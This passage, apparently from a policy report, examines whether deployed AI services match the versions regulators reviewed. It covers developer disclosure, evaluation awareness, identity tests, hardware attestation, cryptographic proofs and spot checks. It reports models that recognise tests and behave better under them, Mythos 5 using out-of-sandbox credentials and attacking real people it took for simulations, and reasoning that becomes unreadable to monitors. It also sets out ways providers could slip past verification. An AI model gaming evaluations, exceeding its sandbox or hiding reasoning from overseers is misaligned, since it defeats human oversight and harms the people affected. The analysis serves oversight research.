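Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the offending images and which version xAI used to fix the problem. The cause could have been the model, a weak filter, the new button or some combination. If the model was at fault, every product built on it may need repair, while a missing filter on X could be fixed there.

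### What companies disclose

These cases became public because people noticed something strange. Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish to find less obvious changes. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall introduced a scorecard that measures how much developers disclose about changes after release. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting companies.

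For each developer, one rater answered 29 questions using public documents and ordinary API access. The questions included whether customers can stay on a specific version, whether release notes mention changes to refusals or filters, and how much notice customers get before a model is withdrawn. Yes-or-no questions earned up to one point and numerical questions up to three, for a maximum of 37. The average score was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. On a separate set of four questions for hosts, six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria.

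The totals combine very different things, such as long notice periods and good safety reports, so the individual answers are more useful:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name points to | 2 |
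| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report naming the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match the model behind the API to its safety evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety tests, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can choose a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't identify the snapshot that produced the results. Anthropic came closest by identifying the released snapshot in its report on Claude Opus 4.7, but customers still have to trust that the company is running this snapshot with the same system prompt and classifiers as in the tests.

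None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using, so chatbot users know even less than API customers.

Researchers could try to detect changes by testing the deployed models, but six of the nine developers have terms that might stop them. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restrict using the service to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses as restrictions because a company could apply them to benchmarking, although a court might read them more narrowly.

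The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a company changes its models often or behaves dishonestly. A developer that changed its filter every week and announced each change would score better than one that never changed it and published nothing. Abraham and Bucknall couldn't see weights, hidden prompts or routing, and a company may keep careful internal records that the scorecard didn't count. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but nobody independently rescored the companies. Meta's low score may partly reflect limited access, since its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for some of the study.

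### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation if a model's benchmark results shifted beyond a set limit, if it refused noticeably more or fewer requests in a fixed safety test, or if it gained a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require updated documentation if the pattern of the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed too much. A component trigger would require the company to log and disclose, within a fixed time, any change to a system prompt, classifier, search system, tool or router.

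The component trigger would cover the loosened chatbot filter, which many existing rules miss, because it applies whether or not the company thinks the change is important. It would probably also have covered Grok's new image button. The flattering GPT-4o might not have set off the capability trigger, since a model can become more agreeable without getting better at any task or refusing different requests. The drift trigger would have been more likely to catch it if the prompts included requests for personal advice.

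The thresholds would be hard to set. If they were too low, companies would file more reports than officials could read. Developers could also learn which prompts the test used and keep those answers stable while other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving secret tests to trusted outsiders, which they concede would only reduce the problem. They would also legally protect researchers who benchmark models in good faith, so that terms of service couldn't stop outsiders from checking what companies report.

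### Why there is no rate for reviewed systems

Llama 4's leaderboard was privately run, GPT-4o's tests were OpenAI's own, and Facchini's audits had no official status, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a system that passed a government review differs from the one the public gets. They also include only differences that somebody noticed. If a company quietly weakened a filter, with no obvious effect on most users, that change wouldn't be among them.

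The rate would also depend on what counts as a difference. If any change of configuration counts, nearly every system will differ from its reviewed version within months. China's standard, for example, calls for weekly updates to keyword lists. The rate could be far lower if a change counts only when it would make the system fail its review. A Chinese chatbot that gave acceptable answers to 96% of the test questions in March and 92% in September would be noticeably worse but would still pass.

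To measure the second rate, a regulator would have to choose approved systems at random and repeat the original tests on the versions that users reach. Neither China nor the United States has published such a comparison. Even a random sample of 50 would help. If all 50 passed again, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all approved systems would now fail.

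## Do models behave differently when they are being tested?

If a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, the results may not show a regulator how the model behaves in use. This submission gap can exist even when the deployed weights, filters and hidden instructions all match the version the regulator reviewed, so comparing versions will not reveal it. Repeating the tests on the deployed system may not reveal it either, because the model could recognise them again and produce the same results.

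Discussions of evaluation awareness often conflate three claims: that a model can tell tests from real use, that it says so in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand, and that it behaves differently as a result. A model can comment on a test without changing its behaviour, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, the regulator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9%. If it also misclassifies 20% of real conversations as tests, its misbehaviour rate in use will be 8.2%. The gap of 6.3 points is the difference in how often the model classifies a conversation as a test (70 points) multiplied by the difference between its two misbehaviour rates (9 points). If it classified 90% of real conversations as tests too, there would be no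 gap, regardless of how often it said it was being tested.

### Telling tests from real use

To find out whether models can recognise tests, researchers usually show them transcripts and ask whether each came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors. Models had scored up to 0.83 on a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham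 and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts.

Smaller models are worse at telling tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with downloadable weights, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of the skill was recognising exam-like wording. When the researchers used both exam-like and casual wording for tests and for real use, the best score fell to 0.622 and some models did no better than guessing. Larger models seem to rely less on format and more on context, according to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), so rewording a test may not disguise it from them.

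The transcripts of real use can mislead too. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A model may therefore seem good at spotting tests when it is partly recognising the writing style of another developer's models. The scores of 0.76 to 0.89 don't correct for this.

A direct question also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they didn't test.

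### Saying so

Before its release in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). According to Anthropic's system card, as cited by Li and colleagues, the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

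In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. The company said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

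But a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and there is no figure from ordinary use to compare with the 96%. If Mythos 5.2 considers that possibility just as often while fixing a customer's spreadsheet, its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real work. The Beam Model Technical Report gives mostly similar rates for tests and ordinary use, which suggests that this can happen.

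A regulator also can't assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models could be used to separate test questions from real ones better than chance in every model. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no stated awareness of being tested. The questions that looked most test-like in the internal activity weren't reliably the ones that prompted a remark about testing. These models were much smaller than Mythos 5.2, so the percentages probably don't carry over to it.

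The number of remarks about being tested can also change because a model writes differently. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, commented on tests about 30% more than Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. OpenAI warns that "metagaming", its term for reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task, may become unreadable in what a model writes as training continues. A falling rate of remarks could therefore mean that a model suspects tests less often, or only that it has stopped writing its suspicions down.

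A model's statements that it is being tested can still be enough to spoil the test. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected a test.

### Acting on it

For Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card, investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from an automated audit. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

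cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card offers little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. This is a serious omission. A model that noticed a test and asked the user an extra question could count the same as one that noticed and decided against stealing a password.

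To measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment on covert rule-breaking in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. The model had looked safer partly because it recognised the test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including two by Anthropic, in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signs of this awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour.

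These interventions are crude, however. When Heidari and colleagues altered one model's internal activity too strongly, it returned empty answers, so a change in behaviour may partly reflect damage to the model. The interventions also require access to the model's internals, which a tester working through an API doesn't have.

A simpler method is to tell the model what situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with several different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. But calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. The experiment can't show whether the models believed what they were told.

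A model can also behave much worse while holding a mistaken belief about a test. In the British cyber exercise where an agent submitted malicious code to a real project, Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated.

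That belief doesn't fully excuse the model's conduct, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Better conduct or better recognition?

Newer models do much better on some safety tests. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. OpenAI reports that in a different test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

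Such results could mean that the models have improved or that they have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic and the British institute disagree about which explains the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

There is some evidence for real improvement. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score in Anthropic's audits, at 35% and 36%, but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox's limits in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. If awareness were the main cause, their rates would probably be much closer. The comparison is imperfect because the awareness scores come from a different set of scenarios. Anthropic has also trained its newer models not to break rules when they work alone. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of its researchers, told Wired that this could be a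 main reason for the improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

O'Rahilly was discussing Siren, an Anthropic test that gives agents routine tasks and leaves something useful just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to get outside it, in 21–32% of scenarios. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A company that spells out its rules might therefore see far less of this behaviour than Anthropic did in the test, even if its model never suspects it is being tested. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that Siren's rates don't estimate how often such behaviour happens in everyday use.

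Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

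### Realistic tests, replays and observation

Li and colleagues offer a method for scoring how recognisable each test is, and recommend publishing the scores next to the safety results. Evaluators can also use the scores to find the worst tests. The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real work, but this has limits. A password left within easy reach looks suspicious, yet a test without any temptation can't show whether the model resists it. Mythos 5 took the people in the British exercise for simulations even though they were real, and the exercise's realism allowed the model to affect them. The institute no longer switches on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

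Evaluators can also replay real conversations. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. The user's words are genuine, but the earlier answers usually come from another model. Even after Li and colleagues removed and rewrote up to nine messages, they could still detect the original model's influence on how test-like a conversation seemed. A replay also can't show how the user would have responded to the new answer.

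Like any random sample, a set of replays will usually miss very rare behaviour. An outside reviewer would also need access to private conversations, which a developer may be unable or unwilling to share.

Observing a deployed model shows how it behaves in use, but only after the public is exposed to it. Monitoring often relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected. A model may also behave differently in use because users and testers make different requests, so a difference doesn't prove that awareness of being tested caused it.

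A developer could reduce that last problem by taking a random sample of requests from real use, giving them to the same snapshot in its test environment, and comparing the model's behaviour in the two settings. Since the requests would be identical, a consistent difference would point to the environment. The comparison would work much better for common requests than for the rare, dangerous ones that concern government reviewers most.

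## Can outsiders verify that the deployed model is the reviewed one?

Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use makes sense only if both involve the same system. With ordinary software, a regulator can make this checkable with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If the regulator publishes the hash of an app it has reviewed, anyone who downloads the app can compute its hash and check that the two match.

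Outsiders can verify a downloaded copy of a model's weights by comparing its hash with that of the reviewed weights. They can't do this for a hosted model, because users never receive the files. A company could publish the correct hash of the reviewed weights while running different ones on its servers. The weights are also only one layer of a hosted service. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that such a service assembles its layers anew for each request. Two people who ask the same product the same question at the same moment may therefore reach different combinations of layers.

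### What a stable name would mean

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. Let *i* be a name, such as "gpt-4.1", and let *C* be the circumstances in which people want to rely on a safety finding, such as a period of time, a country or a group of users. Write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that someone reaches through the name in circumstance *c*. The name is stable over *C* if there is a single configuration *s* such that

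*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

A model's name is stable within given limits, such as a period of time, if everyone who uses the name within them reaches the same system. If the name is stable wherever people use a finding, the finding is "bound" to an identifiable system. Otherwise, the finding may still be true of the system the reviewers tested, but nobody can tell whether that system is the one now answering questions. For example, if reviewers test a chatbot in March and the company loosens its filter in April, the name is stable over March but not over March to May.

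The definition treats two configurations as different only if they differ "materially", so somebody still has to decide whether a new graphics chip is a material difference. Laws that depend on a "substantial modification" raise the same problem.

OpenAI's system fingerprint is the most detailed identifier Ristea and Mavroudis found from any provider, but it wasn't stable for any of the six model names they tracked, even though they always sent the same prompt with the same settings from the same account. The most stable name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints in 11,600 responses, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of those responses. The general name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

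The fingerprints did carry some information. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of them with the August 2024 snapshot it pointed to at the time, while two other dated snapshots shared none with any other name. But OpenAI writes the fingerprint field itself, and a company that wanted to hide a change could keep sending the old fingerprint. OpenAI also hasn't published exactly what the field covers, and it has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

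### Comparing the answers

Outsiders can instead compare behaviour, which requires only access to the service and something to compare it with. The tester sends the same prompts to the reviewed model and the live service, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Comparing the answers word for word doesn't work, because models choose words partly at random. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, removed that randomness and put 100 questions to two open models. The answers from commercial hosts still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

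Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole sets of answers. For two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token, a word or part of a word. With *x* for answers from the reference and *y* for answers from the live service, the statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

*D* = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

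*D* is large when answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, and close to zero when the two sources are the same.

Suppose a tester asks each system three times to describe the sky in two words. The reference system answers "clear blue", "clear blue" and "pale blue". The live service answers "pale grey", "pale grey" and "clear grey". Within each group, the three pairs of answers share two words, one word and one word, an average of 4/3. The nine pairs with one answer from each group share four words in total, an average of 4/9. So *D* = 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 4/9, or about 1.78.

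To judge whether 1.78 is large, the tester pools all six answers, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and recalculates *D* each time. Of the ten possible splits, two give 1.78 and eight give −0.44, so the p-value is 0.2. This is weak evidence, even though one system always said blue and the other always said grey. With three answers from each system, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, so a real test needs many more answers.

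Gao and colleagues' test used ten answers to each of 25 prompts. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a host had added a watermark or reduced the model's numerical precision, though it was much weaker at detecting a reduction to only 16 bits. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after just 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, though the test couldn't show why.

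### Honest variation and partial substitution

A company may use a different version of the model for only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the answers from a lower-precision version, this kind of test did no better than chance.

Honest hosts also differ from one another. They choose different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), penalise repetition differently and add default instructions, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for these differences. The test calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, measured in standard deviations from what is typical. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks typical, which removes most differences that affect every answer. Individual answers from a substitute model should still stand out, so the test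 flags the service if more than five to eight of 200 answers, depending on the model and the type of request, are over three standard deviations from typical.

Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The researchers also adjusted two earlier tests, Gao and colleagues' test and a 2025 test described in *DiFR* (2025), to allow for the same honest variation. On short answers, neither detected any 10% substitution. The 2025 test ranks one live answer against about 100 from the reference model, and every rank should be equally likely if all the answers come from the same model.

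The new test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. On long answers, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older version. This matters for regulators because a deployed system is more likely to be closely related to the reviewed model than completely different from it. But an update normally changes the source of every answer, which should usually be easier to detect than a change to a quarter of them.

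Mei and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. *KBF* (2026) needs only stored answers. A tester asks questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where even its mistakes are consistent, and counts how often the live service repeats the stored answer. If a reviewed model repeats its answer to 95% of such questions, about 190 out of 200 should match, with a standard deviation of about three, so 175 matches would be strong evidence of a change. The method caught all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests, but with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%. The method would also probably miss a loosened filter, because the model would make the same factual mistakes as before.

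### What behavioural tests can and can't see

In principle, these tests cover every layer at once, because every layer can affect the answers. When a host added its own system prompt, Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. But a flag doesn't show which layer is responsible, and the tests detect a changed layer only if their prompts trigger it.

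The number of tokens that an API reports for a prompt can help outsiders detect changes to a model's hidden instructions. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) studied Ox Alpha, a model that an unnamed developer released in August 2026. Its API reported exactly 75 more tokens than the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for every prompt in the main set, regardless of length. This suggested that the two models divided text into tokens in the same way and that Ox Alpha added a fixed hidden instruction. The developer later confirmed that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5.3 line. A regulator could send the same prompt every week and watch for a jump in the count. However, a company could avoid detection by rewriting its instructions at the same length or leaving them out of the count.

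A company that recognises a test can often pass it by sending the test prompts to the reviewed model while a cheaper or less restricted one answers everybody else. It can recognise the test from well-known prompts or from the tester's account. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest testing from varied accounts and locations with questions that resemble ordinary traffic. They would publish some of the questions so that others can repeat the test, and keep the rest secret and change them regularly. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while those to the secret ones shift, the company may have tuned its system to the public set.

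### Attestation by secure hardware

Hardware attestation checks the configuration directly. The company loads its serving software and weights into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The hardware produces hashes of the loaded software and weights and signs them with a key that the chip maker built in. An outsider uses the chip maker's public key to check the signature, then compares the hashes with those from the review. The protected environment can also sign each answer, so that a user can check that it came from there.

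Protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced output by less than 3%, although the first word took about 16% longer to arrive. The slowdown could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips.

The company has to cooperate and have suitable hardware. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips. The outsider must also know what each hash represents. Cai and colleagues conclude that this requires open-source serving software, though a regulator could perhaps inspect private code under a confidentiality agreement instead.

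Attestation can cover any layer that the company puts inside the protected environment, including prompts and filters. A hash comparison has practically no random error, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was a harmless security patch or a loosened filter, because both change the hash. A regulator that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon be overwhelmed, so it would need an up-to-date list of approved hashes and a quick way to add to it.

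Knowing the test in advance doesn't help a company much, because the test has no special prompts to recognise. The company could still run attested servers for inspectors and ordinary servers for the public, unless users' apps reject unsigned answers. It could also leave the filter outside the protected environment. It has physical possession of the machines too, and according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the technology company noze, the H100's attestation doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Outsiders have to trust the chip maker's keys and security instead of the AI company's word.

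### Cryptographic proof

With a cryptographic proof, outsiders don't have to trust the chip maker. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that binds the company to them without revealing them. After answering a request, the company generates a proof that a model with those weights produced the answer. Anyone with the commitment, request, answer and proof can check the proof without seeing the weights.

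A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck verifies such sums. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover's reply halves the remaining problem. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes *n* rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. A false total has only a tiny chance of passing. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts that chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for the recent system of the same name.

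Checking a proof is fairly quick, but producing one takes much longer than the model takes to answer the question. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg. The hardware and settings differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| System | Model | Proving speed | A main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Covers one pass through the model |
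| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Repeated proofs leak the weights |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Checks one output token by default |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | Handles about 16,000 tokens |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving every answer a popular chatbot gives would be expensive, but a regulator could demand proofs for 1,000 past answers for about $64. If the regulator chose the answers after the company had sent them, the company couldn't use the approved model only for those requests.

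Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's most likely next token matches the usual version's at 86.3% of positions, so a proof is useful only if the company serves the whole-number version. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, but it also uses a whole-number version, and it doesn't check the random choice of tokens.

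Song's design works with the ordinary version, and its commitment also covers number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. To save time, the design checks only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

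Even a company that knows how a proof system works can't realistically forge a proof, but it can cheat within the proof's tolerance or in a layer that the proof doesn't cover.

### Why the same weights can come with a different filter

A deployed model produces an output from its weights, a hidden prompt and the user's question, and a filter then decides what the user sees. A proof about the weights covers how the model produces its output, but not the filter. If the company replaces the filter, every proof about the weights remains valid, even if users now get answers that the old filter would have blocked.

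Proofs that a reply came from the approved weights could make a weaker safeguard look more trustworthy. When a strict filter blocks an answer, the user gets a standard refusal, which has no such proof because the model didn't write it. If the company loosens the filter, the user gets the model's answer with a valid proof attached, so the share of replies with proofs rises.

When Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. An identity test on those answers would detect a different model, even though Anthropic had openly built the fallback into the product.

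Song's first version leaves out external classifiers but could cover them with a separate commitment. That would show which classifier ran, but the company would also have to prove that it ran on this request with the approved blocking threshold, and that the software acted on the result. Attestation has the same requirement, since a correct classifier provides no protection if the program around it doesn't act on its score.

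A behavioural test can detect a loosened filter if the prompts are close to what the filter blocks. Suppose a filter stopped 270 of 300 borderline requests in March and only 240 of them in June. That drop is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the test used 300 ordinary requests instead, of which perhaps 15 came near the filter, the same weakening would let through about one or two more, too few to notice.

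### What a regulator would have to keep

All three methods compare the live system with something from the review, so a regulator that keeps only its final report has nothing to compare it with. It would need to keep the reviewed snapshot, a set of reference answers and a hash of each layer.

The snapshot has to include the prompts, classifiers and settings as well as the weights, and it has to keep working after the company retires the model, which Facchini's audit showed can happen within a year. A regulator could hold a copy itself, but frontier weights are an obvious target for thieves. It could instead keep only the hashes and require the company to preserve the snapshot, or use a secure facility that neither side controls alone. With the weights, the original prompts and the random seed that determined each choice of words, a regulator could also re-run selected answers. Song considers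 this an effective check, and it takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof.

Reference answers are easier to store. The regulator would need several answers to each prompt, because one answer doesn't show how much the model's answers normally vary. It would also have to record the date, language, settings and surface, and whether a filter or fallback model intervened. Some prompts should be borderline requests that test the filters.

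If reviewers collected the stored answers through the company's own service, the company has seen the prompts and may have kept them. Anthropic, for example, retained Fable 5 users' prompts and outputs for 30 days. A working snapshot avoids this problem if the regulator can still run it on hardware outside the company's control. Even years later, the regulator can write new questions and collect fresh reference answers without showing the company the questions in advance.

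The company should separately hash the weights, system prompt, each classifier, each classifier's threshold, routing rules, tools, search index, numerical precision and serving software. A single hash would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights or a threshold. To keep a short setting such as a threshold private, the company should mix a secret random number into its hash, because otherwise anyone could find the setting by hashing every plausible value. For layers that change constantly, such as Chinese providers' keyword lists, the regulator would also need a dated log linking each new hash to the change the company says it made.

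## What can spot checks and inspections after approval catch?

A regulator that has kept a snapshot and a set of hashes still needs somebody to compare them with the live service. One way to do this is a spot check, a usually unannounced inspection of a sample of deployed systems or their answers. Spot checks can find faults, and they can also make companies more careful if enough of them expect to be inspected. Both effects depend on how many conversations the inspector samples, how they are chosen, and what happens to a company that fails.

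### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a probability *p* of containing a violation, whatever happened in the others. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of finding it in 300 conversations | Chance in 3,000 | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
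|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | About 3 million |

An inspector who finds nothing wrong in 300 conversations can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a violation. The inspector could still easily miss a fault that occurs in one conversation per thousand, which would affect 1,000 people a day on a service with a million daily conversations.

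The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, so 300 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions. It also assumes that the inspector recognises every violation. If grading software wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, someone will have to read about 30 false alarms to find about three real violations in a sample of 3,000.

Finding a violation also doesn't prove that the system has changed. If the approved version failed in one of every thousand conversations and the deployed version fails in two, an inspector needs about 9,000 conversations for a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Where the law bans the content outright, as in China, officials can act on a single bad answer without making this comparison.

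Targeted probing can find failures with far fewer questions than random sampling. Suppose the chatbot fails only on questions about combining medicines, which make up 1% of conversations, and gets 10% of those wrong. An inspector who asks only about combining medicines has a 96% chance of finding a failure within 30 questions. A random sample would need about 3,000 conversations for a similar chance, because the overall failure rate is one in a thousand.

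Targeted tests work only if the inspector has some idea where to look. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular phrase, and one conversation in ten million contains it, a random sample would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including one. A targeted test would also miss the behaviour unless the inspector guessed the phrase or learned it from a user, an employee or a log.

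### When a check deters

Let *g* be what a company gains by departing from its approval, for example by running a cheaper filter. Let *q* be the probability of an inspection, *d* the probability that the inspection detects the departure, and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*q* × *d* × *F* > *g*.

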